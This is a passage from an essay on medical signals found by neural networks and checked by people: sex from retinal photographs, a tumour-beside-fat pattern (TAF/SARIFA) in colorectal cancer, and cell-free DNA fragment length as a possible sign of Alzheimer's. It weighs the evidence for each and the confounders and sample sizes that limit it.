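The certain label rules out a mistaken answer key. It does not rule out confounders.

The camera is unlikely to explain the network's accuracy. UK Biobank photographed everyone with the same model of camera, so the network couldn't have used it to tell the sexes apart. Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, taken with a different camera. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, but almost all of the loss was in eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. In eyes without it, accuracy was 85.4%. Results do vary between datasets. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, Munk and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.80 from the same type of photograph.

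Men and women in the Vancouver test sets did not differ significantly in age. A difference would have been easy for a network to exploit, since Poplin and colleagues could predict age to within about three years. Ethnicity is harder to rule out, because the Vancouver data did not record it and Poplin and colleagues could partly predict it too. If the ethnic mix differed between the men and women at the hospital, the brightness of the ring might reflect that difference.

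When Dieck and colleagues covered parts of 120 retinal photographs with grey squares, they found that the network's output depended strongly on the area around the optic disc in 80% of them. This is evidence against a suggestion, made half-jokingly by colleagues of Dieck, that networks were detecting mascara. The suggestion had some basis, because Lang and colleagues found that make-up in photographs of the outside of the eye was correlated with a model's prediction of low haemoglobin.

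Women have two X chromosomes and switch one off at random in each cell, which might leave a pattern in the retina. The researchers also tested whether the network was using this pattern, by running it on photographs of the eyes of people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X and could not have the pattern. The network still classified 33 of the 36 photographs as female, so the researchers dropped the hypothesis.

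Eye size is the most serious candidate. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters and body height…*, measured 1,653 healthy eyes on a Japanese island. Men's eyes averaged 23.71 mm from front to back and women's 23.28 mm. The gap is about half a standard deviation. That is enough by itself to pick out the man in about 64 of 100 pairs of one man and one woman, nearly as many as the participants managed after their lesson.

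The researchers then looked within each sex. Their index of how feminine a retina looks had a correlation of −0.12 with eye length among men and −0.13 among women, so length accounts for less than 2% of its variation within either sex. The index's correlation with height was −0.40 in the whole group but roughly zero within each sex, as expected when two things are related only because both differ between men and women. Eye size therefore explains little of what the 42 measurements capture. The vessel counts from Vancouver need the same check, because a camera with a fixed angle of view captures more retina in a longer eye. If eye length explained the counts, they would still be a valid sign of sex, but the doctors would have learned about a difference in eye size rather than in blood vessels.

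### Work since 2025

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) studied eyes damaged by diabetes. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar, and two networks still predicted sex with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75, so these confounders are an unlikely source of the signal. The saliency maps highlighted the central retina in women and the disc and outer vessels in men, and the researchers suggest that the disease may therefore threaten sight differently in the two sexes. They did not check this hypothesis by measuring specific features on new images. Only five of the 14 hypotheses in their earlier study passed that check, so this one deserves caution until somebody tests it.

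Yamashita and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the features behind the networks' accuracy "remain elusive". In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school students* (2023), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues followed 109 eyes from age 8.5 to 11.5. The accuracy of judging sex from their measurements rose from 56.3% to 73.1%, which suggests that sex hormones might play a part. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had more feminine retinas by the same index, but neither condition was significant in an analysis that included age, sex and smoking.

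The signal also complicates the search for signs of disease. *Shortcut or Overlap* (Sharma, 2026) studied RETFound, a general-purpose model trained on 1.6 million retinal images. It used images from ODIR, one of the two collections in the 2023 study. When Sharma removed the directions for age and sex from the model's activations and retrained a simple glaucoma classifier on the result, the classifier's AUROC fell by 0.022. The drop could mean that the original classifier used age and sex as a shortcut, or that glaucoma changes the retina in some of the same ways as ageing.

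To tell these apart, Sharma paired each eye with glaucoma with a healthy eye from someone of similar age, and repeated the test. Removing the directions still reduced the classifier's performance by 0.008 more than a control with shuffled ages and sexes did. That difference practically vanished when he also matched the pairs for sex, so part of what had looked like a sign of glaucoma was a sign of the patient's sex. Anyone who extracted a concept from that classifier might have taught it to doctors as a fact about the disease.

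### What a panel would have decided

Suppose a hospital had asked a panel of ophthalmologists, before any of this work, to judge a machine that classified retinas by sex. Korot and colleagues call the idea "previously inconceivable" to people who had spent their careers looking at retinas. The panel could have examined the photographs, found no sign of the patient's sex, and concluded that the machine was exploiting a flaw in the data. The scores of the 26 ophthalmologists in Vancouver, which were no better than guessing, would have supported that conclusion.

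They would have been wrong about a signal strong enough to give the right answer in 97 pairs out of 100. They failed to see it only because nobody had taught them what to look for, and 15 minutes of teaching was enough to change that. The recorded sex of each patient exposed the error. For a condition that no record or test can confirm, the same panel could reject an equally real signal without anyone finding out.

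## A tumour pattern found twice, by a network and by pathologists

A patient's sex is already known when their retina is photographed, but it may take ten years to learn whether a cancer will kill a patient. However, hospital archives hold slides of tumours that surgeons removed decades ago, and death records show what happened to those patients. Researchers can therefore use survival to check any sign that a machine finds in the slides.

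In stage II colorectal cancer, the tumour has grown deep into the bowel wall, or through it, without reaching the lymph nodes. In stage III, it has reached them. Chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small subset of stage II patients, and doctors can't reliably pick out those patients without better signs.

### From survival times to a kind of tissue

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to rank patients by risk from their slides alone. The slides, from the Medical University of Graz in Austria, had the standard haematoxylin and eosin (H&E) stain. The researchers built the system on 3,652 cases from 1984 to 2007, then tested it on 1,239 other cases from the same years and 738 from 2008 to 2013.

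Nobody told the network what to look for. It scored random patches of tissue from in and around each tumour, and training adjusted the score $f$ to maximise

$$\prod_{i:\,O_i=1}\frac{e^{f(X_i)}}{\sum_{j:\,T_j\ge T_i}e^{f(X_j)}}.$$

Here $X_i$ is the set of slides from patient $i$, $T_i$ is the time of death or last contact, and $O_i=1$ if the patient died of the cancer. Each fraction compares the score of one patient who died with the scores of everyone still under observation at the time of death, and it grows as the network scores that patient higher relative to the rest. A patient who moved away after four years still counts in the comparisons up to then, so incomplete records remain useful.

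The AUROC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 in the first test group and 0.69 in the second. This is far below the 0.97 for predicting sex from retinal images, but still useful. Among stage II patients treated after 2007, 86% of the low-risk group and 57% of the high-risk group survived the cancer for five years.

Wulczyn and Liu (2023) recall in *Learning from deep learning*, a Google Research post, that common interpretability techniques gave no clear insights into what the network had learned. Nine facts that doctors already record, such as the patient's age and the depth of the tumour, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's risk scores.

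Wulczyn and colleagues used a second network, which other researchers had trained to measure how similar ordinary photographs look, to sort 100,000 patches into 200 clusters. For every patient they calculated the percentage of patches in each cluster. These 200 percentages explained 73% of the variation in the risk score in the first test group and 80% in the second, and ten of them explained 57% and 61%. One of the ten clusters consisted of out-of-focus patches, mostly of mild-looking tumour. In the first test group, patients with more of these patches had lower risk scores, perhaps because the tumour was mild-looking or because of the blur.

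Patches in one cluster had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next-highest cluster averaged 0.97. Patches in which pathologists had marked tumour inside blood or lymph vessels, a well-known sign of a poor outcome, averaged 1.03. The top cluster showed small clumps of abnormal tumour cells beside a substantial amount of fat, and the researchers named it the tumour adipose feature, or TAF. The amount of TAF alone predicted death from the cancer within five years with an AUROC of 0.66 in the first test group and 0.68 in the second, nearly as well as the whole network.

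The patch scores came directly from the survival network, so it clearly gives such tissue high risk scores. It's less clear which part of the image raises the score. The clusters came from a different network, and the researchers did not alter any patches to see whether the score changed, for instance by drawing a band of fibrous tissue between tumour and fat.

TAF predicted survival even among patients whose tumours were all in the same depth category, T3. This matters because depth is an alternative explanation for the link between TAF and survival. A tumour usually has to grow through the muscle of the bowel before it meets much fat, and doctors already know that deep tumours are worse.

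### Two pathologists in Monza

Five of the researchers, two of them tissue pathologists, tried to learn the feature. They studied 50 example patches, practised on 50 more and then classified 200, with accuracies from 87.0% to 95.5%. The two pathologists scored slightly lower on average than the other three. The answer key was the clustering algorithm's labels, so the exercise tested only whether people could learn the algorithm's category.

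L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), checked TAF against patient deaths instead. Two pathologists learned to recognise TAF from the published examples, then examined glass slides from 258 patients in Monza, Italy, under ordinary microscopes. Without knowing what had happened to the patients, they graded each case as having no TAF, one spot, several spots or widespread TAF.

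They chose the same one of the four grades in 72% of cases. On whether TAF was widespread they agreed in 90%. But most tumours did not have widespread TAF, so two people could agree often by chance. The usual correction is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, here about two thirds. The result was 0.69. By comparison, studies of tumour in blood or lymph vessels, which pathologists routinely report, have found values as low as 0.23 to 0.28 on the same stain.

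The table gives the hazard ratios, adjusted for stage. A hazard ratio of 2 means that at any given time patients are dying at twice the rate of those with no TAF, the comparison group.

| Amount of TAF | Patients | Death from any cause (95% interval) | Death from the cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| One spot | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several spots | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
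| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Only widespread TAF was linked to a visibly higher risk, although L'Imperio and colleagues call the association quantity-dependent. Their planned main comparison was between patients with several spots or widespread TAF and everyone else. The hazard ratio was 1.55 for death from any cause and 1.86 for death from the cancer, but the interval for cancer deaths (0.95 to 3.62) included 1, which means no effect.

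The two readers resolved their disagreements together before the analysis, so these figures reflect their joint judgement. One pathologist alone would probably predict a little less accurately. Google helped fund and design the study, and members of the original team analysed the results, although the Google researchers did not collect the data.

### The same pattern, seen by eye in Augsburg

Meanwhile, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had noticed something similar in their routine work. The tissue around a bowel tumour usually reacts by walling it off with fibres and inflammation. In some aggressive cases this reaction was missing, and tumour cells lay directly against normal fat. Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, strictly defined the pattern as a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells touching fat cells at the tumour's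 advancing edge, with no reaction in between. A single such spot makes a case positive.

Of 449 colon cancers in two groups, 25% were positive for the pattern. Two pathologists working separately reached kappa values of 0.87 and 0.77. In a timed sample, assessment took an average of 21 seconds per case. In the first group, positive patients died of colon cancer at 3.5 times the rate of the others after adjustment for known risk factors. In the second group, the adjusted ratios were 1.5 for death from any cause and 1.5 for distant metastasis, and neither was statistically significant.

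*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) checked the TAF patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published against the definition of SARIFA. Of the 175 patches, 117 (67%) met it, including all of the 25 most typical. In most of the others, fibres, inflammation or mucus separated the tumour from nearby fat.

None of 125 patches from outside the TAF cluster met the definition, but this does not prove that TAF includes nearly all direct contact. If 2% of patches outside TAF showed contact, a sample of 125 would include none of them about 8% of the time. TAF is only one of 200 clusters, so 2% of the patches in the other clusters could contain more direct contact than TAF does.

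The comparison also suggests that the pathologists' definition may be better. Among 138 American patients whose tumours had no direct contact with fat, the 45 with TAF did not have significantly worse survival than the rest. Being close to fat without touching it may therefore matter little for survival. But with so few patients, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The two features also differ in the amount required. One spot is enough for SARIFA, but in Monza one spot of TAF carried no extra risk. Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues (2024), in *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, report that survival drops most between no SARIFA and a little, and describe an "identical effect" for TAF, but the Monza figures show the opposite for TAF. Some of the single spots in Monza may have lacked direct contact, or 26 patients may have been too few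 to reveal the risk. Either way, findings about SARIFA do not automatically apply to TAF.

### How independent the discoveries were

The agreement between Graz and Augsburg is good evidence because the two methods tend to make different errors. A network can rely on blur or on differences between scanners or stain batches, which a pathologist would not mistake for biology. Pathologists notice features that are striking or that they have recently read about, but this does not bias a network trained on patient deaths.

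In terms of probability, rediscovery multiplies the odds that the pattern matters by

$$\frac{P(\text{rediscovery}\mid\text{the pattern matters})}{P(\text{rediscovery}\mid\text{it does not})}.$$

The Augsburg pathologists did not pick one of the 200 clusters at random. If they had, their chance of picking the riskiest would have been 1 in 200, so the bottom of the fraction would be tiny and the evidence overwhelming. Anything that steered both groups towards fat for reasons unrelated to survival makes the evidence weaker.

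In 2021 the two groups used the same stain on different slides. If preparing the slides sometimes tore away thin fibres between tumour and fat, both groups would have seen contact that wasn't there. They could then have misdescribed the pattern, but this would not explain why the patients died sooner. Both groups also studied tumours deep enough to reach fat, so depth could have misled them in the same way.

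Earlier research is a bigger concern. Martin and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which fat cells supplied colon cancer cells with energy, which gave them a reason to be interested in fat. They also say that the pathologist J. R. Jass had described similar features in an older classification of tumour borders, so the idea was not wholly new to pathology.

They probably discovered the pattern independently, even though their paper came out five months after the one from Graz and cites it. Their hospital's review board approved the study protocol in May 2020, eleven months before Wulczyn and colleagues published. The approval doesn't show when they settled on their definition.

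Later confirmations are less independent. The 2024 comparison had authors from both teams, who had an interest in finding that their discoveries agreed. Krogue and colleagues (2023) found in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* that inflamed fat with occasional tumour cells was their network's strongest sign of spread to the lymph nodes. But some of these researchers belonged to the same Google and Graz group, and only 11 of their 35 published examples met the definition of SARIFA.

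Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* that a different survival network also gives higher risk scores to tumours that touch fat. Their study covers more than 4,000 patients in four cohorts, but the main comparisons of contact with fat used only 196 American patients and a small German cohort. Researchers had already studied SARIFA in both groups, and the team already knew which pattern it was looking for.

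Some networks have picked out different features. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues mention one whose predictions depended mainly on fibrous tissue and the cells that make it, and another that linked poor survival to the amount of fat on the slide but not to contact between fat and tumour. Anyone counting the networks that agree also has to count these exceptions.

### What the deaths establish

*Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven cohorts with 5,932 patients and found an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from colorectal cancer (95% interval 1.55 to 2.01) and 1.53 for death from any cause. The estimate of 1.77 is about half the 3.5 from the first Augsburg group, but the effect is still clear.

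Foersch and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers*, studied only locally advanced tumours and still found worse survival among SARIFA-positive patients, so depth category does not account for the difference. In two Finnish cohorts with 1,876 patients, Tapiainen and colleagues compared SARIFA with tumour budding, an established sign in which cells break off at the tumour's edge. After full adjustment, only SARIFA still predicted death from the cancer.

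An advantage of using old slides is that the patients' doctors had never heard of SARIFA, so it could not have influenced their treatment decisions. But the doctors did know about related risk factors, and in the second Augsburg group, 47% of SARIFA-positive patients received chemotherapy, compared with 30% of SARIFA-negative patients. If the chemotherapy worked, it would have made SARIFA look less dangerous than it is.

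Survival data also depend partly on opinion, because someone has to decide why each patient died. In Monza, 40 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF and 81 of the other 195 had died within eight years. Only 16 and 20 of those deaths, respectively, were recorded as caused by the cancer, and L'Imperio and colleagues warn that missing documents may have hidden others. Counting deaths from any cause avoids this problem but includes many unrelated to the tumour.

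All the pooled studies were retrospective, and nobody has yet shown that scoring new patients for SARIFA improves their care. The pattern predicts the course of the disease much better for groups of patients than for individuals.

### Other cancers

Lao, Tian and Guan (2026) pooled studies of several cancers and found an overall hazard ratio of 1.52 for death from any cause (*The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes*). They work in China and were not involved in the discovery, but nine of their 14 studies came from Germany, and many of the colorectal patients also appear in the other meta-analysis.

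| Cancer | Hazard ratio for death from any cause | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 1.48 | 1.37–1.61 |
| Stomach and gullet | 1.65 | 1.44–1.89 |
| Pancreas (one study) | 1.64 | 1.10–2.43 |
| Prostate (one study) | 1.29 | 0.76–2.20 |

The definition also changes from organ to organ. Most pancreatic tumours touch fat somewhere, so researchers had to set a minimum amount of contact. In the prostate study, researchers tried a similar threshold, requiring contact on at least a third of the slides. Mikhaleva, Martynova and colleagues (2026), in *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer*, point out that this threshold was chosen using the same 301 patients it was tested on, and that even then the difference in survival was not significant. They recommend using SARIFA in prostate cancer only for research.

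### Cause

Fat might feed the tumour. An aggressive tumour might simply reach fat sooner, or a weak immune response might let it spread without being walled off. Patients with SARIFA would die earlier under any of these explanations, so survival data cannot show which is correct.

Several studies found that genes involved in handling fat, especially *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active in tumours with SARIFA. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a sample containing more fat would give the same result. The colorectal measurements came from whole pieces of tissue, and the more active genes also included *ADIPOQ* and *PLIN1*, which are characteristic of fat cells.

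Better evidence comes from stomach cancer, where researchers measured gene activity separately in different parts of the tissue. Märkl and colleagues report that *FABP4* was more active in the tumour cells too. In one tumour, a stain for fat showed droplets inside tumour cells near fat tissue but none at the tumour's centre. In prostate cancer, tumour cells at the edge made more CD36 protein when SARIFA was present, but not more FABP4.

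Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the immune system and the tissue around the tumour are involved. The Finnish researchers found fewer T cells in SARIFA-positive tumours and more macrophages of a type that tends to help tumours. A German study of 96 patients found higher levels of enzymes that break down the material between cells, which might explain the missing wall of fibres. Wulczyn and colleagues had suggested obesity as a possible link, but the Augsburg group found no association with body mass index.

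A larger sample has already overturned one conclusion about SARIFA. *Novel biomarker SARIFA in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Grozdanov and colleagues, 2023) found no link between SARIFA and known high-risk mutations in 207 patients. *The relationship between Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), Warburg-subtype and survival* (Offermans, Reitsam and colleagues, 2024) found one in a Dutch series of 1,727, where mutations in the *BRAF* gene occurred in 23% of SARIFA-positive tumours and 14% of SARIFA-negative ones.

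All of this evidence comes from tumours examined after surgery, so it cannot show what came first, as an experiment could. Blocking FABP4 has shrunk ovarian tumours in preclinical models, so the protein can matter to a cancer that grows in fat, but nobody has shown that preventing contact with fat slows a bowel cancer.

### Benefit from treatment

A sign of poor prognosis can help with a treatment decision even if it doesn't predict how well the treatment works. Suppose chemotherapy cuts the death rate by a fifth in everyone. If 40 in 100 patients with the sign would otherwise die within five years, chemotherapy prevents about six of those deaths. If 10 in 100 patients without it would die, chemotherapy prevents about two. The side effects might be worth accepting only for the first group.

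A stronger claim is that the treatment works better, in relative terms, in positive patients than in negative ones. To support it, researchers have to compare treated with untreated patients in both groups and test whether the two effects differ, preferably in a randomised trial. The closest evidence so far is a later analysis of the MAGIC trial, which randomly assigned stomach cancer patients to surgery alone or surgery with chemotherapy. Only SARIFA-positive patients appeared to benefit from the chemotherapy, but doctors no longer use that drug combination as standard care.

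In the Dutch colorectal series, too, only SARIFA-positive patients clearly lived longer with chemotherapy. Lao and colleagues take this as a hint that SARIFA could predict who will respond. But Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues note that the effect of chemotherapy did not differ significantly between positive and negative patients. Even when chemotherapy works equally well in both groups, chance can easily make the benefit look clear in only one.

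Predictions from gene activity also don't support the idea that SARIFA-positive patients benefit more from standard chemotherapy. They suggest that positive tumours resist oxaliplatin, a common drug for bowel cancer, and they show no difference in response to fluorouracil, another common drug.

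## DNA fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the bloodstream. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes that the lengths of these pieces can help to detect Alzheimer's disease. The idea came from examining the inside of a neural network, as did the sign based on tumour cells beside fat. Goodfire checked fragment length on 25 people, whereas researchers have checked the tumour sign on thousands of patients. Fragment lengths also depend on what happens to a blood sample after it is drawn, so a network could learn real differences between samples that have nothing to do with the disease.

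Inside a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes. Enzymes cut it most easily between the spools, so many fragments are about 167 base pairs (letters) long, with 147 from around the spool and the rest from a short linker. DNA also carries chemical tags called methyl groups, whose pattern differs between cell types. Earlier searches for Alzheimer's in cell-free DNA concentrated on these tags, as in *Artificial Intelligence and Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiling* (Bahado-Singh, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2022). Cancer researchers first used fragment length more than 25 years ago, according to *Fragmentation signatures in cancer patients* (Curtis, Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied fragment length to Alzheimer's.

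### How Goodfire read the model

The network, Pleiades, belongs to Prima Mente, a company that uses AI to study brain diseases. In *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token is either one letter or a methyl group. The model first learned to predict the next token from those before it.

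To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente's researchers added a classifier on top of the model. It combines the activations for individual fragments into a summary of each region of the genome, then combines those summaries into one score per person. They trained it on 81 people from an Oxford University study, about half of them clinically diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Goodfire says the classifier performs about as well as the leading protein markers. But Decoding Bio notes in *BioByte 127* that Pleiades' developers found it hard to say what biology lay behind its predictions.

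Goodfire began with probes, simple models like the classifiers researchers use to find concept vectors. Probes on the last layer of Pleiades predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its position in the genome less accurately. But a model that reads a fragment one letter at a time would almost inevitably represent its length, whether or not the Alzheimer's classifier uses it.

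To find out what the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and calculated how steeply the diagnosis changed with each feature. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most.

This is better evidence that a model uses a concept than the retina study had, because it connects the features to the model's output. It is still indirect, since a feature that rises with length might respond to something else that longer fragments have more of, such as places where a methyl group can attach. One test would be to select fragments so that patients and controls had the same mix of lengths, then run the classifier again. If the classifier relies mainly on length, it should lose most of its accuracy.

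Goodfire also plotted the activations in three dimensions and found that the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve, ordered by length. It looked for points where the curvature changed, on the theory that the model represents those lengths more precisely. Some of these lengths matched known biology, including the 167 base pairs of a nucleosome with its linker. The write-up describes 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another. This inconsistency matters little because biologists already knew which lengths were significant.

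### From 2,478 candidates to 11

Goodfire then tried to do without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions of the genome where methylation distinguishes four cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. This produced 2,478 candidates, far too many for a study of 81 people. Even if none were related to the disease, about 124 would differ between patients and controls at the usual 5% threshold.

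To narrow down the candidates, Goodfire drew 100 random samples from the 81 people, allowing repeats, and selected the most useful candidates in each. Eleven were selected in at least 90 of the samples, and Goodfire combined them into a score using logistic regression, a standard statistical model. Repeated sampling removes candidates that depend on one or two unusual people, but it can't remove a coincidence across the whole group, because every sample comes from the same 81 people.

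Measures of very short fragments were overrepresented among the 11, which fits Goodfire's hypothesis that disease leaves DNA less protected. Some of the regions are also near genes with a known or plausible link to Alzheimer's, but this is weak support because so many genes have a plausible link to the brain.

The key test used 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate Oxford study of memory and ageing. They differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and possibly in how staff had collected their blood and sequenced its DNA. For comparison, Goodfire applied the same selection process to two older kinds of marker, methylation and an estimate of which cell types the DNA came from.

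| Markers in the classifier | AUROC on 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

### How many people a firmer answer would need

Goodfire concludes that fragment length "generalizes better" than the older markers. The interval for length excludes 0.5, so the classifier probably does better than guessing, but its performance could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. The interval for methylation reaches 0.79, so methylation could be as good as length appears to be.

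Overlapping intervals don't settle the matter, because what counts is the uncertainty of the difference. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, which gives standard errors of roughly $s_1=0.10$ for length and $s_2=0.13$ for methylation. The standard error of the difference is

$$s_d=\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2r s_1 s_2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the errors of the two estimates. If $r$ is zero, $s_d$ is about 0.16. The difference of 0.23 then has an interval from about −0.09 to 0.55, which includes no difference at all. Both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so $r$ may be above zero, but it would have to be about 0.5 before the interval excluded zero. That seems high for two classifiers that use different information, one of which barely beats guessing.

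Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% threshold, a study with a similar mix of patients and controls needs roughly

$$n\approx 25\left(\frac{2.8\,s_d}{d}\right)^2.$$

If the true difference is 0.23, that would take about 100 people. But first estimates from small studies are often too high, as the retina measurements were. A true difference of 0.15 would take about 220 people, and one of 0.10 about 500. Measuring just the AUROC for length to within 0.05 either way would take about 380.

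The apparent benefit of combining markers is even less certain. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, each patient would appear in a twelfth of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC. A change in one patient's score could then move the AUROC by as much as 0.08, while adding both older markers to length raised it by only 0.06.

The comparison is also limited because Goodfire built its own versions of the older markers from the same 81 people instead of running published tests. A methylation test that other researchers had developed on more patients might have done better.

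### Disease or the handling of blood

Even a study of 500 people could precisely measure an effect unrelated to Alzheimer's. Goodfire concedes that the features behind a model's predictions may reflect "underlying disease biology or artifacts of data collection", and that it can't determine which from its analysis.

There is good evidence that sample handling changes fragment length. Markus, Contente-Cuomo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, divided one pool of plasma, the liquid part of blood, among seven commercial DNA extraction kits and got significantly different fragment sizes. They also compared 219 samples from clinics. Short DNA made up a median of 91.1% of the total in plasma processed immediately and 82.5% in archived plasma. The likely reason is that blood cells burst and release long, uncut DNA while a tube sits unprocessed.

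Good sample handling can limit the problem. In 23 healthy volunteers, Markus and colleagues found no significant difference between blood processed within an hour and blood kept in preservative tubes for up to 72 hours. But there is no standard correction for badly handled samples. *Evaluation of automatic cell free DNA extraction metrics* (2025) lists 27 studies of sample handling and calls their conclusions somewhat contradictory, partly because few measured things in the same way.

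Sample handling would be a confounder if patients gave blood at a hospital clinic, where tubes wait for hours, and controls gave it at a research centre that freezes samples promptly. A second cohort collected in the same way would have the same error.

As a useful precaution, Goodfire replaced each measurement with its rank among the 354 regions in the same person, which cancels any effect that shifts every region equally. An artefact would have to affect some regions more than others to change the ranks. DNA from burst white blood cells might do that, since the regions come from both brain and immune cells. However, Markus and colleagues measured contamination by fragments of several hundred base pairs, while many of Goodfire's 11 measures concern fragments shorter than 147. Their results show that handling can change fragment lengths, but they don't establish that it changed Goodfire's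 measures.

Illnesses other than Alzheimer's could also confound the result. Curtis and colleagues studied 882 people and found that fragment patterns thought typical of cancer, including an excess of short fragments, also occurred in people with blood clots or autoimmune diseases. The patterns correlated with levels of proteins that indicate inflammation. *The circulating cell-free DNA landscape in sepsis* (2025) found that fragmentation correlated with blood tests of liver function, probably because a failing liver clears DNA more slowly. If the Alzheimer's patients had more infections or worse liver function than the controls, the classifier could have detected that difference.

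Goodfire also tried its final classifier on a Parkinson's disease dataset and got an AUROC of 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. An interval that narrow implies a group of more than 100 people, so this result is firmer than the main one. It is evidence that the classifier is not detecting a signal common to all diseases that destroy neurons, and perhaps that it is not detecting general ill health. But a classifier that had learned how one set of Alzheimer's samples was handled would also fail on Parkinson's samples from elsewhere.

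### Experiments that would separate them

The most direct experiment would be to draw several tubes of blood from each person and handle each tube differently. In *Pre‐analytical optimization of cell‐free DNA and extracellular vesicle‐derived DNA for mutation detection* (2026), researchers separated plasma from cancer patients' blood at seven set times, from 1 to 96 hours after the draw. An Alzheimer's study could use the same design to test the effect of delay, running the 11-measure classifier on each tube. If a person's score changed with the delay by as much as patients' scores differ from controls', handling could explain the result. If the score barely changed, researchers could rule out delay and then test extraction kits, freezing and sequencing.

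A second study would recruit people with memory complaints before anyone knew their diagnosis. Everyone would give blood in the same clinic under the same rules, and the laboratory would assign samples to sequencing batches at random. The researchers would fix the 11 measures and their weights in advance. They would record inflammation and liver function, and check whether the score correlated more strongly with Alzheimer's than with either.

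Doctors who diagnose Alzheimer's from symptoms sometimes mistake another dementia for it, so a clinical diagnosis is partly a matter of judgment. A brain scan for amyloid, the protein that builds up in the disease, is a better check, though amyloid can also build up in people who have no symptoms.

Researchers could also use stored blood from long-running studies to separate the effects of disease from those of sample handling. They would compare people who were healthy when they gave blood but later developed Alzheimer's with people who stayed well. Nobody had yet been diagnosed, so staff could not have handled the two groups' samples differently because of a diagnosis. This comparison wouldn't rule out other illnesses as an explanation, and a negative result would be hard to interpret because the signal might appear only after symptoms begin. Showing that Alzheimer's itself shortens the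 fragments would require laboratory experiments on the cells that release them.

### Larger studies and commercial interests

Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger groups was under way. Neither company appears to have published the results by early December.

The closest thing to an outside test comes from Johns Hopkins University. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA fragments from 1,576 people and found changes in many illnesses, including neurodegenerative ones. They built and validated a classifier for liver disease, but ecancer's *AI-based liquid biopsy may detect liver fibrosis, cirrhosis and chronic disease signals* (2026) reports that they had too few people with the other conditions to build a classifier for each.

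A data-archive record, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, goes further, reporting that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645. Its other groups are almost the same size as those in the Johns Hopkins article, so it probably describes the same project. The record makes Goodfire's idea more plausible, but it gives no accuracy figure and concerns patterns across the whole genome, not the 11 measures.

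Both companies stand to gain if the marker works. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* is a "customer story" about services it provided to Prima Mente, which hopes to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Staff from both companies wrote the study. The study is candid about its limitations, but Goodfire's sales page *Life Sciences* omits them and describes the marker as "outperforming prior biomarker classes" and as a "major finding in the natural sciences". This is a good reason for an outside group to run the next test.

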